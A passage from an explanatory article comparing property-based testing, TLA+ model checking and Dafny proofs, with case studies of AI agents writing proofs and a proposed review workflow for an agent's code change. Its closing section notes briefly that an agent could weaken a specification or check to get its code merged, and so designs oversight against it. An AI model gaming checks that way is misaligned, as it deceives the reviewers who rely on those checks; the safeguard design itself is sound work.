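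Estimates of working time show a smaller improvement. Lean FRO reports that a proof about the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for blockchains, took 27 working days with AI. Without AI it was estimated to take five to six months, about four or five times as long. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof that any transaction its blockchain accepts can pay its fees, which is similar to the rule that the account is never overdrawn. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and the company wouldn't be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of the work. Both comparisons rely on guesses by people who did the work only once.

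The improvement also depends on how much of the problem someone has already solved. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents moved the verified compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. According to Tom's Hardware, the original work took six years. But the agents had a complete design and a finished proof to follow, while the original developers had to find out which theorems were true.

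Very large proofs are also hard to coordinate. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the first groups of agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent can pick any open statement and rely on the others before anyone has proved them, much as Dafny verifies a call using the method's contract without looking at its body. The failed attempts supplied only about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

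### Specifications still take people

Companies with smaller projects report the same shift that DeepMind does. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Claude wrote proofs with little human involvement, but the definitions and statements that everything else relied on were harder to write than the proofs.

Some of that effort is worthwhile because it checks published work. The company's paper had claimed that one of its protocols revealed nothing about a secret, but the formal version showed that it could reveal a negligible amount. The authors had missed the mistake in 30 pages of dense mathematics, though it made no difference to practical implementations. The DeepMind researchers likewise found that writing specifications for real code tested the published literature.

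Another way to save effort is to generate the specification from something that already exists, as Anthropic and Theorem did with fuzz tests. For the translations in Theorem's *lf-lean*, a tool called rocq-dove generates the specification from the old program. People write the generator once and can use it for every program they want to translate. Theorem argues that this also works for new features, since many of them largely rearrange what the old code did. It might work for a faster version of the bank's withdrawal loop, but it wouldn't work for deciding whether a retry can succeed after a deposit.

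### Rechecking and maintenance

The size of a code change is a poor guide to how much work it will take, including verification. The seL4 developers recorded the effort that several changes to their kernel required. Adding a system call that bundled a few existing ones took a day to design and implement, and less than a person-week to verify. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions that the whole proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

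The kind of change matters as well. For the account, the work would look roughly like this:

| Change | Property test | TLA+ model | Dafny proof | Machine-code proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faster loop with the same results | Rerun | None, if the atomic steps stay the same | Perhaps new invariants | New proof for the loop |
| A new version of the compiler | Rerun | None | None, but users must trust the new compiler | New proof wherever the instructions change |
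| Retries may succeed after a deposit | New property and generator | New action and rules | New contract and proof | New specification and proof |

The machine-code proof removes the compiler from the trusted base, but each new build can invalidate parts of the proof. A company that releases software daily would need new proofs each time. Dafny proofs avoid this problem, but a small edit or a new solver version can break them for reasons unrelated to the code.

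*SafeJIT* (2026) describes a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while the program runs. The compiler has about 6,500 lines of C and about 485,000 lines of Lean, a ratio of 75 to 1. The ratio is this high partly because the researchers proved the same C code twice, once compiled for RISC-V and once for x86-64. Each proof alone has 34 to 41 lines for every line of C, compared with 23 for seL4.

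The first version of SafeJIT had 4,400 lines of C and a ratio of 45 to 1. The proof grew fastest when the researchers added optimisations such as register allocation, which decides which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage. Optimised code is harder to prove correct because it relies on facts established elsewhere, such as that a value from an earlier step is still in a register.

Compiling each code generator as a separate function keeps rechecking fast. When one changes, Lean mostly rechecks the proof of that function and reuses the rest. Stepping symbolically through straight-line code takes 5 to 25 seconds for each loop in a function, so a function with ten loops takes about one to four minutes. That is tolerable for a single edit, but a change to the processor model could affect nearly every proof, and rechecking them would take much more machine time.

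Agents could greatly reduce maintenance work by writing new proofs instead of repairing broken ones. Claude already did something like this when it fixed a library and proved the new version. Agents often write longer proofs than people do, but length matters less if nobody will edit the proofs by hand. The Rust cryptography project still used Lean's automation and detailed instructions to the agents to keep its proofs manageable, and only 14 of them exceed 500 lines.

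Long-term maintenance is the least certain part of the case for cheap verification. The Anthropic and DeepMind projects both date from autumn 2026, so neither has yet been maintained through years of new features, staff changes and tool upgrades. seL4's figures come from people who knew their proof well, while a team that inherits six million lines written by agents may not know why any of it works.

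### Reading what remains

A checker can handle millions of lines of proof, but people still have to read the parts it does not check. For Signal, Libnanews' *Signal* puts these at about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description. Only contracts and assumptions cover the low-level cryptographic components. At 100 lines an hour, which is fast for unfamiliar formal definitions, one person would need about 260 hours, or more than six working weeks, to read the 26,000 lines. Those lines are a small fraction of the 6.5 million lines of proof, but about three times the length of seL4's source code.

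Succinct made the review much easier by placing the English theorems from its paper next to the Lean versions and laying out the code so that the matching parts lined up.

Another model could do the reading, but Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, told Wired that he doesn't want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to sitting an exam that you wrote yourself. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto* reports the interview. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* disputes the related assumption that formal code must be good code. The paper describes first-hand experience of writing plenty of formal code, some of it bad, and warns that definitions and theorems can be as sloppy as any other program.

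People also spend time directing the agents. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an expert acting as project manager for Claude Code, which could complete many complex steps but needed guidance through the formalisation as a whole. The RISC-V interpreter was built without such a person, so small projects with clear requirements probably take less of this time than they used to. The DeepMind team still involved people at key stages.

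### Tests and models are still cheaper

Even at a few dollars a line, a proof costs much more than a search for bugs. At $3 a line, the $5,474 that Maaz and colleagues spent on testing 100 Python packages would pay for proofs of roughly 1,800 lines of Rust. Unlike the tests, the proofs would cover every permitted input.

Property testing also requires human work that models haven't eliminated. People must decide whether each test failure is a real bug, in addition to working on the specification. Proofs don't need this extra step because the checker verifies each result.

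The time and effort that model checking takes are harder to estimate. Agents can now write a first specification quickly, so newcomers probably need less than the two to three weeks that Amazon's engineers took to learn TLA+. Checking that the specification matches the code still takes extra work. Machine time hasn't fallen in the same way, because each extra worker or message still multiplies the number of states to check, whoever wrote the model.

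## Choosing and combining the methods

A proof takes far more work than a property test, so most teams will save proofs for code where a mistake does the most damage. The choice also depends on the kind of fault. A Dafny proof of the sequential account program, for example, doesn't rule out the race between the bank's two workers. An agent can draft everything in the first row of this table, but a person has to approve it.

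| | Property-based testing | TLA+ | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person must supply | Rules for correct results, and the range of inputs worth trying | The atomic steps, the rules, the fairness assumptions and the bounds | The contract and every definition it uses |
| What a pass establishes | No sampled run broke a rule | No reachable state of the bounded model breaks a rule | Every permitted input satisfies the contract, if the trusted base is right |
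| Typical misses | Rare inputs, overlapping calls, weak rules | Code that differs from the model, faults that need larger bounds | Races, slow code, faults in unproved connecting code, anything the contract omits |
| Relative effort | Lowest | Medium, and more to compare the model with the code | Highest |
| Code it suits | Parsers and data handling | Concurrent protocols, including retries and recovery from crashes | Small critical cores |

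The bank could use all three. Property tests suit the code that reads requests from customers' phones, a TLA+ model suits how several workers handle retries, and Dafny suits the `step` function that calculates the new balance. A team that can use only one method should usually start with property tests, because they run the real code and don't require a new language. If the team is mainly worried about concurrency, TLA+ is the better start.

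### How much a stated rule helps

All three methods require someone to write down a rule. An Anthropic experiment from December 2026 suggests that a written rule also helps an agent that only reads the code. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the researchers collected 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression libraries zstd and Brotli.

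Claude Mythos 5 received the source code from before each fix and got credit if it submitted an input on which the faulty and repaired versions gave different results. It had three runs per bug with each method and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. The researchers told it the rule that the bug broke in half of the trials, and it had to work out the rule from the code in the other half.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
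|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs, which no proof checker verifies | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which uses a solver to find inputs that reach a given point | 0 | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

Neither property-based testing nor machine-checked proof was among the four methods, so these results don't show how either compares with code review. Fuzzing, the closest of the four to property-based testing, found only one bug even with the rule. That fits the earlier evidence that a correct rule is of little use if the generated inputs rarely break it, although other explanations are possible. Anthropic has studied property-based testing separately and considers it suitable for many of the logic bugs that cause security vulnerabilities.

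For the two successful methods, having the rule that a bug broke mattered more than the choice of method. But the researchers already knew which rule that was and supplied it. A developer who writes twenty rules for a new program doesn't know which of them the code breaks, or whether the list includes the one that matters, so the benefit in ordinary work is probably smaller.

Newer models found more of the 21 bugs when they reviewed code without the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1, Opus 4.5 found 5 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain some of this improvement, since Opus 5 and later models could recall, without seeing any code, at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024. Mythos 5.2 found 10 of the 12 bugs that at least one model recalled, but only 5 of the other 9. Those nine may just be harder to find, since Opus 4.5 also did worse on them even though it had recalled none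 of the 21.

A stated rule can also help a fuzzer. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes Code-Augur, in which an agent that judges code secure has to add its reasons to the source as assertions. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that break them. In the faulty account program, an agent that thought no withdrawal exceeds the current balance would have to write `assert amount <= balance` before the subtraction, and the list 70, 50, 20 would break the assertion. On two benchmarks, Code-Augur found 34% to 370% more bugs than the best existing tools.

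### Bugs that turned up during formalisation

Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, reports several bugs that Claude missed in ordinary review. Monad accepts transactions before executing them, based on account balances that are three blocks old. The design reserves up to 10 units of Monad's currency in each account so that accepted transactions can still pay their fees.

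The first written design enforced this reserve only for the sender of a transaction. If Alice had delegated her account to a smart contract, a transaction from Bob could empty the account, and Alice's accepted transaction could then fail to pay its fee. Engineers found the mistake while proving in Rocq that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. In June 2026, they gave the same design to Claude Opus 4.8, which missed this bug but found another, perhaps subtler one.

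They found another bug while proving that some C++ code matched its model. The code read past the end of one array into the next, which the C++ standard doesn't allow even when the two are adjacent in memory. Opus 4.8 missed it even when prompted to look for this type of error.

The proof missed a third bug because it covered only the formal model, and the bug was in the code. The bug crashed a server on Monad's test network. Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to find it from the code and the design document. The engineers then gave Opus 4.8 a formal specification of the faulty function and asked for a proof sketch, but the sketch it wrote was false. It found the bug when they asked for a counterexample in the same conversation. The company now asks for counterexamples before proofs, because agents sometimes spend days trying to prove a false statement.

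Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, has described a similar experience. According to Tolmach and Klaus, he asked Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. With a couple of short prompts, the model produced 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and race conditions.

Both are practitioners' reports without controls. Category Labs tried a handful of bugs it already knew about and says the sample is too small for firm conclusions. Opus 4.6 missed one of its design bugs in a plain review, but Opus 4.8 found it in a plain review three months later. Cherny's account doesn't show how many of the 16 fixes an ordinary review with the same model would have produced, and his employer sells the model. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs are real. They think formalisation helps because it forces a model to state its assumptions,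 but they point out that finding bugs this way doesn't show the rest of the code is correct.

Category Labs also cites a way to estimate how many bugs remain when two methods search the same code. If the first finds n₁ bugs, the second finds n₂, and m are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose code review finds 12 bugs in the bank's software and property tests find 10, with 4 in common. The tests caught a third of the bugs that review found. If they also caught a third of all the bugs, there are 30 in total, and 12 are still undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the two methods find bugs independently. If both tend to find the easy bugs, the overlap will be larger and the estimate too low.

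### Cedar: a proved model and tested code

Amazon's access-control language Cedar combines proof with random testing. An application asks Cedar whether a user may perform some action, and Cedar decides by evaluating policies that permit or forbid it. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe the process:

1. Engineers write a short, executable model of Cedar in Lean. It has 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 lines of production code in Rust.
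2. They prove properties of the model, for example that Cedar denies a request whenever a policy forbids it.
3. A generator produces millions of policies, user data and requests. The test runs the model and the Rust code on each input and compares the answers.
4. Property tests check parts that have no model, such as the parser. Printing a policy and parsing it again must give the same policy.
5. The team saves a small set of useful inputs and reruns them whenever the code changes. The full random tests run daily, for six hours per property.

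The proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, the part that checks policies for type errors before anyone uses them. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs. The engineers found it when they tried to prove that the validator always finishes, and random tests would have been very unlikely to trigger it. The tests found 21 other bugs.

| Check | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Access decisions agree with the model | 6 |
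| The validator agrees with the model | 4 |
| Printing and parsing a policy preserves it | 6 |
| Formatting a policy preserves it | 2 |
| Policies that the validator accepts never cause type errors | 3 |

When the model and the code disagree, either one may be wrong. In one case, the model rejected a valid way of writing an internet address. In another, the model and the code counted the length of a string in different units, and the team dropped the feature because it would have confused users too.

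The generators needed as much care as those for the account. If the test drew policies and user data independently, most policies would refer to things that didn't exist, so the engineers generate a schema first, then data and policies that fit it. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in one generator's policies were simply "true" or "false", which tests very little. A new generator reduced this to 9.7%. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their tests missed, two of them because the generators didn't systematically produce malformed policies.

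The proofs cover every input to the model, but only tests check that the Rust code matches the model. The advantage is that engineers can rewrite the Rust code without repairing a proof. They considered verifying the Rust code directly, but in 2024 the available tools supported too little of the language. That reason is weaker now, given the recent proofs of Rust programs and compiled libraries.

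### IronFleet: a proof from design to code

IronFleet, the 2015 research project whose server Fonseca and colleagues later tested, also proved the connection between the design and the code. It handles concurrency in the style of TLA+ and the details of the code in the usual Dafny way, with everything written in Dafny:

1. The developers specify the whole system as if it were one machine. IronRSL runs copies of a program on several machines so that it survives failures, and its specification requires the same outputs as a single copy that handles requests one at a time. The specification has 85 lines.
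2. They describe the protocol as a set of machines that take atomic steps and exchange messages. They then prove that each protocol step either matches a step of the specification or leaves the specification's state unchanged, like a stuttering step in TLA+.
3. They write ordinary sequential code for one machine, with fixed-size integers and messages made of bytes. Dafny proves that each pass of its main loop matches one protocol step.
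4. On real machines, the steps overlap in time. A separate argument shows that overlapping steps have the same effect as atomic ones if the code follows a rule about its network operations. Dafny checks that the code follows it.

Developing the IronFleet method and building two systems with it took about 3.7 person-years. The systems had 5,114 lines of code and 39,253 lines of proof, or nearly eight lines of proof per line of code. Cedar has only about one line of proof for every three lines of Rust, because its proofs cover the model and not the Rust code. Checking all of IronFleet's proofs one after another took more than six hours, but developers rarely waited longer than eight minutes because cloud machines checked them in parallel. An unverified competitor handled up to 2.4 times as many requests as IronRSL, one of the two systems, partly because every optimisation to IronRSL needed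 a proof.

AI agents would reduce the work that both designs require today. IronFleet's approach still makes sense mainly when a fault in the connection between design and code would do serious damage and the code rarely changes. Cedar's approach suits code that engineers change often. With either approach, someone still needs to read the specification. IronFleet's specification, for example, didn't require the server to carry out a repeated request only once.

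### Current practice at Amazon

*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes how Amazon's cloud business chooses among these methods. Many of its engineers struggled with TLA+, so since 2019 the company has developed P, a language that describes a design as state machines exchanging messages. Engineers working on the storage service S3 used P when they changed its design so that every read returns the latest write, and the model exposed several design bugs early. The PObserve tool compares logs from tests and production with the P specification, much as trace validation does.

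Engineers find timing bugs in real code with deterministic simulation, which runs a distributed system on a single thread and controls the scheduling, the clock and the order of messages. A test of the bank's server could then make both workers read the record before either debits the account. Amazon invests in full proofs for critical security boundaries, such as those in Cedar and in the software that separates customers' virtual machines.

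According to Brooker and Desai, engineers now also simulate the overload caused by retries, which Amazon's early models couldn't predict, sometimes by adding probabilities to an existing TLA+ or P model. The bank would need this simulation too, because its phones retry after a timeout.

The same specification can be used to check a design, monitor logs, simulate load and supply the expected results for tests. Each use makes writing it easier to justify. This account comes from Amazon employees and doesn't measure how many bugs each method prevented, so it is better evidence of what a large company finds practical than of which method works best.

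### An order of work for an agent's change

Suppose the bank asks an agent to add deposits and to let a retry succeed after a deposit. The following sequence of steps combines the practices above, though no study has tested it as a whole.

1. An agent lists the questions that the request leaves open, each with an example. If a customer with 30 tries to withdraw 50, deposits 40 and retries, should the balance be 70 or 20? Someone responsible for the bank's accounts answers.
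2. In a fresh conversation, an agent drafts the contract, the properties and the TLA+ rules from those answers. The person from the bank approves the examples, and a developer who can read the notation approves the formal text. The coding agent can't edit the approved files.
3. TLC checks the new design, because the change affects retries. An agent also looks for inputs on which the contract gives an answer that the bank wouldn't want.
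4. The coding agent writes the program and runs the example and property tests after each edit. It starts on the Dafny proof of `step` only once those tests pass.
5. The agent proposes the change, and a server that it doesn't control runs the checks again before anyone can merge it into the main code.

| Check | When it runs | What blocks the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the approved specification | Every proposed change | An unapproved edit to a contract, definition, property or model |
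| Example and property tests, including saved inputs | Every proposed change | Any failure |
| Deliberate faults in the code | When the properties or generators change | A harmful fault that passes every test |
| TLC | When the atomic steps, retries or crash handling change | A violation or an unfinished run |
| Comparison of test logs with the TLA+ model | When code that the model describes changes | A log that the model doesn't allow |
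| Dafny | When `step` or its contract changes | A failed proof, a timeout or a new assumption |
| Long random tests and larger TLC models | Every night | Nothing, but a failure stops the next release |

Few changes need every check. Making a loop inside `step` faster requires running the tests and writing a new proof, but the bank doesn't have to decide anything new. A change to the wording on a screen needs only ordinary tests and someone to read it. Thoughtworks recommends combining property tests, deliberate faults and formal models, and says that teams still have to review the specifications.

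If a check fails because the specification is wrong, the agent can propose a correction, but the people who approved the original have to approve the new version too. Otherwise, the agent could weaken a rule to get its code merged.
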